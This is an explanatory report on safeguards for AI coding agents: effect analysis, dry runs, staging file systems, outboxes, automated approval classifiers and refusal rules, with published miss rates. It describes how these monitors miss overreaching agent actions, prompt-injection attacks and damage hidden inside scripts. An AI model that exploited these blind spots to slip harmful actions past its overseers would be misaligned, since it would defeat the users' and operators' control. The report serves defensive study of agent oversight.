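| Code analysis | The tool's source code | The kinds of effect the tool can have | Values that appear only at run time, and code the analyser can't read |
| Dry run | The exact request | The target system's own list of changes | Systems that don't offer one, and changes made after it |
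| Staging | The command, which really runs | The changes it made, held apart from the real system | Effects outside the staged system |

### Summarising a tool's code

In April 2026, Adam and colleagues at Brown University presented a prototype that derives a description of a tool's effects from its code. It uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every path the program could take. The analyser follows data from the tool's entry point to functions that affect the outside world, such as those that write a file or open a network connection.

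The researchers label higher-level functions in widely used libraries, which most tools rely on, because system calls are too general to be informative. The same `write` call can change a file, send data over a network or pass data to another program. If a tool makes system calls directly, the researchers recommend that the analyser reject it or report a very broad effect.

The output is a synopsis, a short list of which inputs can influence which kinds of effect. For the `write_file` tool that also uploads metrics, the synopsis has three lines: the path influences a file write, the content influences a file write, and the content influences a network write. The third line reveals the upload, which the tool's description left out.

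A policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy. In the researchers' example, the policy denies everything by default and then adds three rules:

- Allow network writes.
- If the user wants to edit files, allow file writes inside the workspace folder.
- If the session involves sensitive data, deny network writes.

The engine has to reject `write_file` under this policy, even for an open-source project. The path isn't known until the tool is called, so the analysis can't rule out a write outside the workspace. The tool's developer fixes this by wrapping the file write in a small sandbox, code that checks the path just before writing. The client sends the sandbox its limits with each call, so one user can confine writes to a project folder while another allows more.

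The tool's developer could forget to add a sandbox or ignore the limits the tool receives, so a second analysis checks for both mistakes. Once `write_file` passes this analysis, the engine allows it for the open-source project, and the sandbox stops any write outside the workspace. For a company's secret source code, the engine still rejects the tool because the metrics upload has no sandbox and the policy denies network writes.

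The synopsis comes from the server, so the client also needs evidence that the server is running the code the analyser examined. The researchers suggest remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running. This would make a synopsis more trustworthy than MCP's annotations.

#### Four protections in three scenarios

The researchers compared their combined approach with three alternatives: no protection, one fixed sandbox around the whole tool server, and code analysis alone. Each scenario had an intended version that the protection should allow and an unwanted version that it should block.

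In the first scenario, a developer asks the agent to test a network connection, save an API key in a `.env` file, and add instructions to the shell settings file `.bashrc`. In the unwanted version, the agent guesses the wrong folder for `.env`. The second scenario adds the undisclosed metrics upload to a server that handles secret code. The third is the earlier example of an agent that publishes a project with a copied `.env` file, which contains a private key only in the unwanted version.

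| Protection | `.env` file, intended | `.env` file, unwanted | Secret code, intended | Secret code, unwanted | Publishing, intended | Publishing, unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed sandbox | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Code analysis alone | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
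| Analysis and small sandboxes | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

Code analysis alone blocked the legitimate `.env` work because it couldn't determine which files the tool would write. The fixed sandbox blocked the same work because its rules prohibited any change to `.bashrc`. That rule is usually sensible, but it was wrong here because the user had asked for the change.

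"Blocked" in the last column covers two different outcomes. With analysis alone, the engine refused every shell command once the session contained the key. The combined approach could hide the `.env` file from the publishing command, so the agent could still publish the rest of the project.

The result is qualitative and rests on six cases using one tool server, written in Rust. The researchers chose the cases, added the metrics upload and supplied a suitable policy for each prompt. They also replayed recorded sessions with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so the test can't show how an agent would respond to a block. The test shows that the combination can separate good calls from bad ones where simpler protections can't, but it gives no miss rate or false alarm rate.

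The prototype would not help much with the account clean-up. It analyses Rust, while `cleanup.py` is in Python, which is much harder to analyse reliably. It also cannot handle databases, shell commands or web services. A better analyser might find a DELETE query in the script and show the reviewer what operation to expect, but to list the accounts it would also need the rows currently in the database.

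### Asking the target system for a dry run

In a dry run, the system that would make a change computes the result and reports it without saving it. The system has the current data and the exact request, so it can often give the reviewer details that no analysis of the code could.

Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a dry run in which the server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through the usual chain of checks. The server then returns the final object without storing it. A reviewer can therefore see settings that the agent never mentioned but that the defaults or the company's own rules would add.

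Some of these checks are admission webhooks, separate programs that can approve or alter a request. A webhook may also change something elsewhere, so calling it during a dry run could have real effects. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that a dry run fails if it needs a webhook whose configuration doesn't declare it free of side effects during dry runs. This is a safe default, but a webhook with a wrong declaration could still change something during a dry run.

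Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and networks from configuration files, also has a preview. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how the program reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match. The user can save this plan to a file and later have Terraform execute it, so the approval covers a specific list of changes. Without a saved plan, the changes Terraform makes may differ from the preview if someone alters the infrastructure in the meantime. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it.

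A control layer should produce the plan itself, because an agent could make it less reliable. For example, the option `-refresh=false` makes Terraform ignore changes made outside it, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan can be incomplete or wrong. The control layer must also protect saved plans, because they contain any sensitive values in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen.

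Some "dry run" options don't show effects. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, accepts a `DryRun` option that, according to AWS's *Query Requests*, checks only whether the caller has permission. If an agent uses it to test deleting a server, the result is the same whether the server is idle or runs the company's website.

A script's own preview can also mislead the reviewer. Suppose `cleanup.py` has a `--dry-run` option that prints the accounts it would delete. The script's author wrote both the preview and the deletion, and may have used different queries for them. If the preview lists only marked test accounts but the deletion matches every email address containing "test", the reviewer could approve deleting accounts that the preview didn't show.

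A model can also predict the result of a call. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator in which a language model generates plausible tool responses from the call, the tool's input schema and an estimate of the current state. The agent can test a plan and correct its mistakes before it makes real calls. This may improve the plan, but a reviewer shouldn't treat the simulated response as evidence of what will happen, because the model doesn't have the rows in the customer database.

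A wrapper such as `delete_test_accounts` already selects the matching accounts before it marks them as deleted, so the developer can easily add a reliable dry run that returns the selection and stops. An existing script like `cleanup.py` may have no dry run option, and then the harness has to run it somewhere safe to determine what it does.

### Staging the account clean-up

Staging means running an action so that its changes stay apart from the real system until someone accepts them. For the account clean-up, the harness could follow these steps:

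1. Make a fresh copy of each database that the script might open.
2. Run `python cleanup.py` in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to a proxy. The proxy records which database the script tries to open and connects it to the matching copy.
3. Compare the copy before and after the run, and list the differences.
4. If the reviewer approves, delete exactly the listed rows from the real database, leaving out any that have changed since the copy.

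The reviewer might then see this:

> **Database:** `customers`, live (serves customers)
>
> **Change:** delete 60 rows from `accounts`, with no changes to other tables
>
> **Warning:** 2 of the 60 rows have no test marker
>
> **Undo:** restore from the backup made at 02:00 today

| Account | Email | Test marker | Created | Last login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7702 | maria@testa.example | No | 18 June 2024 | 9 May 2026 |
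| 9316 | orders@testa.example | No | 6 October 2026 | Never |
| 4127 | load-test-4@company.example | Yes | 12 January 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| 4131 | test-payments@company.example | Yes | 2 March 2025 | Never |
| *56 more* | | Yes | | |

An employee who has never read the script can now spot two mistakes. The script matched a customer called Testa because of the name, and it counted an account opened yesterday as unused. The control layer can also answer all four questions about the call.

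A tired reviewer could easily miss the two customers' accounts if they were listed in the middle of 60 test accounts, so the harness should put unusual rows first. It can do this only if someone has configured it to treat a missing test marker as unusual.

The fourth step applies the approved deletions instead of running the script again, because a second run could also delete accounts that changed during the review. However, copying a large database takes time and storage, and the copy holds the same private data as the original. The harness could instead run the deletion inside an uncommitted transaction on the live database, but this could lock the affected rows until the reviewer answers.

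*StagedWorkspace* (2026) applies staging to office work. It records each proposed change with a fingerprint of the file it started from and lists conflicts for the reviewer. Because a reviewer can't learn much from a notice that `budget.xlsx` has changed, it shows changed lines for text, changed rows and cells for spreadsheets, and separate slides for presentations.

#### Undo that misses shell commands

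Some coding agents change the real files and offer to reverse the changes afterwards. This helps only if the harness recorded every change. Claude Code can rewind a session's edits, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't cover files changed by Bash commands. Anthropic's developer guide to the feature, *file checkpointing*, adds that the feature doesn't track edits by subagents (helper agents) either. It works best for edits that were already visible, and if a script deletes a folder, the user needs another way to get it back.

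OpenDev's undo log has the same gap, since it records only changes made through the agent's own file tools. Bui explains that OpenDev therefore also saves a snapshot of the project at each step in a shadow repository, a separate store managed by the version control program Git. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git snapshots normally leave out files outside the project and files the user has told Git to ignore, which often include sensitive ones. They add that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent may be able to delete.

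### YoloFS and its experiments

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that stages everything an agent's commands do to files. It sits between the agent and the normal file system, so it covers changes made by a Python script or a compiled program as well as by the agent's own tools. YoloFS writes new versions of changed files to a separate store, and it hides deleted files from the agent while leaving the originals in place. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and can commit or discard them, but the agent can't commit its own changes.

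YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method. The history keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still examine them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls access to files by path. A user can allow or deny access to a folder, make the folder read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. In the `cargo build` example, YoloFS would pause the malicious script when it tried to read the SSH key, and ask the user about that file rather than about the build command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can also turn the answer into a rule that applies to any later command.

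#### Eleven commands with hidden damage

The researchers also ran Claude Code with YoloFS on the 11 tasks with hidden damage, giving it no extra instruction to look for destructive changes. Without YoloFS, the agent had failed 10 of these tasks. With YoloFS, it undid the damage itself in 8, and in the other 3 the changes stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. The real files were unharmed in all 11.

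The agent did well when the damage didn't fit the tool's purpose. In one task, it noticed that a linter, which should only check code, had deleted two files, and it restored the earlier snapshot. It did this even though the linter was a compiled program with no source code to read.

In the three tasks it didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. The agent also accepted an installation script that replaced the project's settings with production defaults and a repair tool that reset two configuration files.

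The experiment had no human reviewers for the staged changes, so it doesn't show how many of those three a user would have caught. A user who knew that the source folder should stay would probably object to its deletion, but someone who trusted the agent's explanation might not.

The projects were also tiny. A deleted file stands out in a list of three changes but is much harder to find among thousands. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took only 3.5 seconds longer than the ordinary file system to commit more than 100,000 files. A person can't check that many files one by one, so a large project would need summaries or automatic checks.

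#### Routine work

The second experiment had 112 tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying, deleting or searching. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and some went through symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead elsewhere. The researchers counted an interaction whenever the user had to act before the agent could continue:

| System | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project | Through a link |
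|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, mostly because commands inside the project no longer needed permission. Codex averaged the same number of interruptions with a sandbox that let commands change project files freely. YoloFS holds such changes for review, whereas a sandbox like this one can't undo them.

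The interaction count excludes the final review of staged changes because the agent has finished by then, and this favours YoloFS. The figures therefore measure how often each system interrupts the agent, not the total amount of reviewing it requires. A test program answered every prompt, choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands, which Claude Code usually asks about.

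Both experiments used models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models might detect more of the hidden damage, with or without YoloFS. Staging doesn't depend on the model, since the file system holds back changes whether or not the agent notices anything wrong.

YoloFS would not protect the customer database, however. It stages changes to files, but `cleanup.py` sends its deletions over the network. If the script ran under YoloFS with the company's usual login, the accounts would disappear immediately and the review at the end could show no changed files. A reviewer could mistake this for proof that the script did nothing.

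### Effects that need a decision beforehand

If a script reads a password and sends it elsewhere, discarding the script's staged file changes doesn't undo the disclosure. By default, YoloFS asks before a command opens files in the user's home folder but lets it read files in the project, which may include a `.env` file with an API key. A user who keeps keys in the project needs a rule that denies access to them or a sandbox that blocks the network. These protections matter more with staging because the harness runs the command before anyone has approved it.

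Messages and payments raise a similar problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that their effects often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't control the systems they reach. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 (6%) describe any way to roll back a change. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint doesn't recall an email or cancel a booking.

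The harness can hold some of these actions in an outbox. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction. The agent's changes to local files go into a separate copy, and its messages and outside requests wait in the outbox. At the end, the system checks everything together and then either releases it or discards it. The condition for releasing a task T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

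C_t stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of outside actions, and W and D are local writes and deletions. The task can commit only if it satisfies C_t, every action in E is still waiting, and the system can still reverse everything in W and D.

Checking the whole task also helps with calls that are harmful only in combination. In the researchers' example, an agent reads logs that contain an API key, writes a summary and prepares a message to a team's chat channel. Like Hossain and colleagues' monitor, Cordon tracks where data came from, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it verbatim.

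Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, all 45 effects went through. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because these were adaptations, the comparison doesn't measure any particular product. The researchers also report that agents using Cordon finished sooner on average, but these times exclude waiting for approval, which is the main burden on a reviewer.

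*Atomix* also holds irreversible actions until it is safe to release them. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. If an action has already reached an outside system and is reversible, *Atomix* tries to compensate with a second action. A refund can compensate for a payment, for example, but the customer may already have received a confirmation.

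An outbox gives the reviewer time but doesn't always reveal the effect. If it holds `refund_order(8812)`, the reviewer sees only an order number, not that the payment company may also close the account. An outbox also works badly when the agent needs a reply to continue. An agent that has to enter a flight's confirmation number in a travel form can't do so until the flight is booked, so it has to stop unless someone approves the booking first.

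The account clean-up could have the same problem if `cleanup.py` emailed each account's owner before deleting the account. During the staged run, the sandbox would block the first email, and the script might stop there. The reviewer would see no deletions and could wrongly conclude that the script was harmless. With an outbox that accepts and holds the emails, the script could finish, and the reviewer would see 60 deletions and 60 unsent messages. Although the company could restore a wrongly deleted account from its backup, it couldn't take back an email telling a customer at Testa that the account was gone.

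## Using an automated reviewer before the human

A list of 60 deletions only helps if someone reads it, and an agent that works for hours can produce hundreds of approval requests. Developers have therefore started having a second model handle routine approvals. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design and gives its first error rates. Users had to turn auto mode on at first, but Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

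### Which calls reach the classifier

The classifier doesn't review every call. Claude Code handles them in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules and allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches.
2. It allows most file edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

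A user's allow rule normally approves an action at the first step, before it reaches the classifier. Auto mode therefore drops rules that allow a whole interpreter such as `python`, so that the classifier still receives commands like `python cleanup.py`. Anthropic accepts that its list of such rules is incomplete. Narrower rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. They can still allow hidden effects, because `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines.

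Programs that call tools create another gap. In Anthropic's Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs, but not the tool calls the code makes. The user's deny and ask rules still apply to those calls, but the agent can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

Claude Code withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, because the agent might argue convincingly that a deletion is safe. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overreaching actions. When the classifier received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

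The classifier is instructed to judge what a command will do, regardless of its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script's text from the earlier call. Claude Code also looks up some facts, such as whether a push will go to a public repository. When a command runs in the sandbox, the agent must name any network hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command.

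None of this reveals much about `python cleanup.py`, because the script was already in the repository and the classifier doesn't receive its contents. The command appears to match the user's request to remove unused test accounts. The database's hostname might show that the database is live, but not that the script also matches customers at Testa. Reading files wouldn't help either if the script were a compiled program or the work happened on a remote service.

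A developer can supply some of the missing information. Anthropic lets a hook attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads that note as information from the application. After a dry run, for example, a hook could add a note that the script selected 60 accounts, 2 of which have no test marker.

### The two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it clears the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons through the same input and makes the final decision. Most calls need only the first stage, which saves time and money.

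Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage alone would have stopped about 850 of them and the two stages together about 40. The second stage reviews only calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms and add misses, but never the reverse. The table shows how much it does of each:

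- share of false alarms released = (8.5 − 0.4) ÷ 8.5 ≈ 95%
- share of caught overreaching actions released = (17 − 6.6) ÷ (100 − 6.6) ≈ 11%

The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to about 9 of only 52 actions. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives a range of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is harder to interpret because it falls between 3 misses (5.8%) and 4 misses (7.7%). It may be an average over several runs.

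The interval covers only chance variation, and how Anthropic chose and used the 52 actions could matter as much. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed, and hidden effects are especially likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, so the classifier may do worse on new actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, also suggests that apparent consent strongly affects the decision. Auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when the instruction to make it was in the user's message.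 Because most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors about authorisation, the 17% is little evidence of how the classifier handles a command whose effect it can't determine.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Auto-review* explains that the agent can act without approval inside its sandbox but must ask before leaving it, for example to use the network or write files elsewhere. The auto-review feature sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

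This reviewer receives more input than Claude Code's classifier, including relevant tool outputs, so it could have the text of `cleanup.py` if the agent had read the file. It can also run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. However, tool outputs can contain an attacker's instructions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off for such monitors, which need context to decide well but become slower, more expensive and easier to manipulate as they receive more of it.

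The sandbox can also expose part of a hidden effect. The command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show whether the script uses the network, but with network access off by default, the script can't reach a remote database unless the agent asks to leave the sandbox, which triggers a review. If the database were a file inside the project, however, the script could delete every row without review.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give figures from OpenAI's internal use. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. They went to the reviewer instead, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

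The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions but only 0.7% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data. Including other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, raised the prompt-injection miss rate to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

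The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% can't serve as a false alarm rate, because users approve some dangerous requests.

### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested auto mode, including on attacks Anthropic had not had access to. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

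That figure combines the attacks Anthropic had studied with those it hadn't. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind.

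Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with real auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious unrequested harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

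These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, with 24 harmful ones in each. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the actual numbers. Users also chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The grading model could have made mistakes too, particularly in judging what a user wanted. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

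Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for some of the drop. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since this test.

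An independent evaluation found many more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted target, extent or risk wasn't. Among the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions, skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April, before several of the changes described above.

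### A test with hidden effects

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on hidden effects. They expanded Zhong and colleagues' set of tasks involving hidden file damage to 102 dangerous tasks, using scripts, Makefiles, chains of scripts and compiled programs. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command, but in which the tool did only what its name suggested.

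Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 64 of the dangerous tasks ended with damage. It also blocked the command in 4 of the 102 safe twins, so a block did not indicate whether the tool was dangerous.

The researchers ran each task once, with another company's model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so these aren't error rates for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But a better classifier would have the same problem, because a dangerous task and its twin differ only in code that the classifier doesn't receive.

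Wu, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in a container with no network access, records what changes, and gives a short report to a model that acts as the reviewer. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the container and tells the agent why. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

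They also ran Caper outside Claude Code and varied what the same reviewing model received:

| Information for the reviewer | Dangerous tasks ending in damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without information about the commands' effects, the reviewer prevented much of the damage but also blocked most of the harmless commands. The predicted effects came from a model that followed references from one file to the next but couldn't read compiled programs, and the reviewer blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program. With observed effects, the reviewer allowed nearly all the harmless commands, and there was little damage. The researchers were evaluating their own system, but they used the same reviewing model in every condition they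 compared.

Who judges the effects also matters. In the same experiment, YoloFS showed the agent its own changes and left it to undo any damage. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 tasks ended with damage in the staged files. This agent was less reliable than the one in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, which corrected 8 of 11 tasks itself.

Caper observes only one run, so a program that detects the sandbox or delays its damage could pass. In one task, `make migrate` deleted three tables from a local database, and Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. But if the script had targeted the company's remote customer database, the container would have recorded only a failed connection, unless the company had supplied a copy.

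### Why the miss rates can't be ranked

Published tests give auto mode very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, data theft | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, retest | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, overreach | Real actions that employees refused or flagged | 17% |
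| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 81% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | File damage hidden in a tool | At least 94% |

The last figure uses the 64 tasks that ended with damage and the 4 in which auto mode blocked the command. It leaves out tasks in which the agent may never have run the tool.

The table does not show that auto mode improved from 17% in March to 7% by August, because the two tests used different actions as well as different versions of the classifier. Apollo's 12% and 7% are comparable because both versions faced the same attacks. To choose a relevant row, a company would need to know which kinds of danger its own agents are likely to cause, and even then the rate might not apply to its systems.

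### The case for automated approval and the main objection

Developers of these systems argue that the realistic alternative is often no review at all. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex with its protections off. A separate reviewer also only has to judge actions, while the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer doesn't get tired either, and in Anthropic's study with paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

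Anthropic says that, with a 17% miss rate, auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

Some of the evidence from customers is weaker than it looks. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a marketing article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with about 26 harmless calls already has a 10% chance of at least one denial. The article is better evidence of where users still want control. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

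The main objection to an automated reviewer is that it has to guess when a command's effect is hidden, just as a person would. Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. The command appears to download model files, but the program it fetches could send out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

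The experiment with safe twins supports Willison on hidden effects, but the developers' case is strongest when the danger is visible in the command or the conversation. For Willison's package, a sandbox that only allows connections to approved hosts would help more than a better guess about what the program does, because it would limit where the program could send the data.

In the account clean-up, the company could let the classifier handle routine commands and require a person's approval for the deletion. Claude Code's ask rules force a prompt even in auto mode. The rule should name `delete_test_accounts` rather than `python cleanup.py`, because rules that match a command's text are easy to bypass. The agent should also have no other way to access the database.

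## Refusing the action

A rule that requires a person's approval for `delete_test_accounts` doesn't cover `python cleanup.py`. The control layer could hold the script for review too, but a reviewer would have little to judge it by, and there may be no reviewer overnight. The layer can instead refuse to run the script, which doesn't require a reviewer. But refusal also blocks harmless scripts, so how well it works depends largely on what the agent can do next.

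### Four grounds for refusal

A control layer can refuse a call on four grounds, and each requires different information:

| Ground | Example | What the control layer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't have the tool | GitLab hides any tool set to Always Deny | The tool's name and the user's role |
| A rule forbids the effect, whoever asks | Claude Code's auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outside party | What data the call sends, and where |
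| The layer can't determine the effect | Claude Code blocks a recursive delete if it can't tell which folder a variable names | Which facts a decision requires, and which are missing |
| Nobody can review the call | Claude Code denies calls that need approval when it runs without a way to ask | Whether the call needs approval, and whether anyone can give it |

GitLab decides whether to withhold a tool before the agent requests anything, regardless of whether the call would have a hidden effect. If the agent's plan needs the withheld tool anyway, the agent receives an error that cites governance policy. Other tools may have the same effect, which weakens this approach. In a read-only session, OpenClaw removes its file-editing tools and also denies its shell tool.

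A hard denial is a refusal that the user can't lift by giving permission in the conversation. Most of auto mode's blocks aren't hard. For example, the user can clear a block on a force-push by naming the branch, though "you can force-push" isn't specific enough. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve data theft, so a user who wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials. A hard denial doesn't help when the effect is hidden, because the classifier has to recognise the effect to block it.

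A user can also forbid an action in the conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". The classifier enforces this, but Anthropic warns that the prohibition can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for a guarantee.

Refusing calls with unknown effects requires some care in how the control layer handles missing information. Suppose a rule allows a script unless the database is live. If the layer doesn't know which database the script will open, a careless program might record "live" as false and let the script run. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a control layer that avoids this mistake by treating missing information as an error. It decides as follows:

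allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

The researchers wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that its decisions follow this formula. The proof assumes that the layer receives accurate information and that every call passes through it. It doesn't show that the rules are right.

Like OpenClaw, Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal. Its `dontAsk` mode, intended for automated jobs, denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user. In auto mode, Claude Code gives the user two minutes to answer a terminal prompt about deleting a critical folder, such as the home folder, and denies the command if there is no answer. After three such prompts expire in a session, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic says this lets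 an unattended session keep working.

### When refusal is the right default

Refusal is the right default when the possible loss is large and irreversible, no available reviewer could judge the tool call better than the control layer can, and the agent has another way to do the task.

Refusing makes sense when an action could cause permanent harm, such as leaking a password, because someone can lift a mistaken refusal later. If the company can easily undo a change, it may do better to let the agent proceed and check the result.

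An employee who has a staged list of the script's deletions and knows that Testa is a customer can judge the deletions better than the control layer can, so the layer should prompt them for a decision. But some users have already decided to refuse certain effects. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. For these users, a prompt only creates a chance to approve by mistake. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, however, so a ban on all deletions would be stricter than most respondents want.

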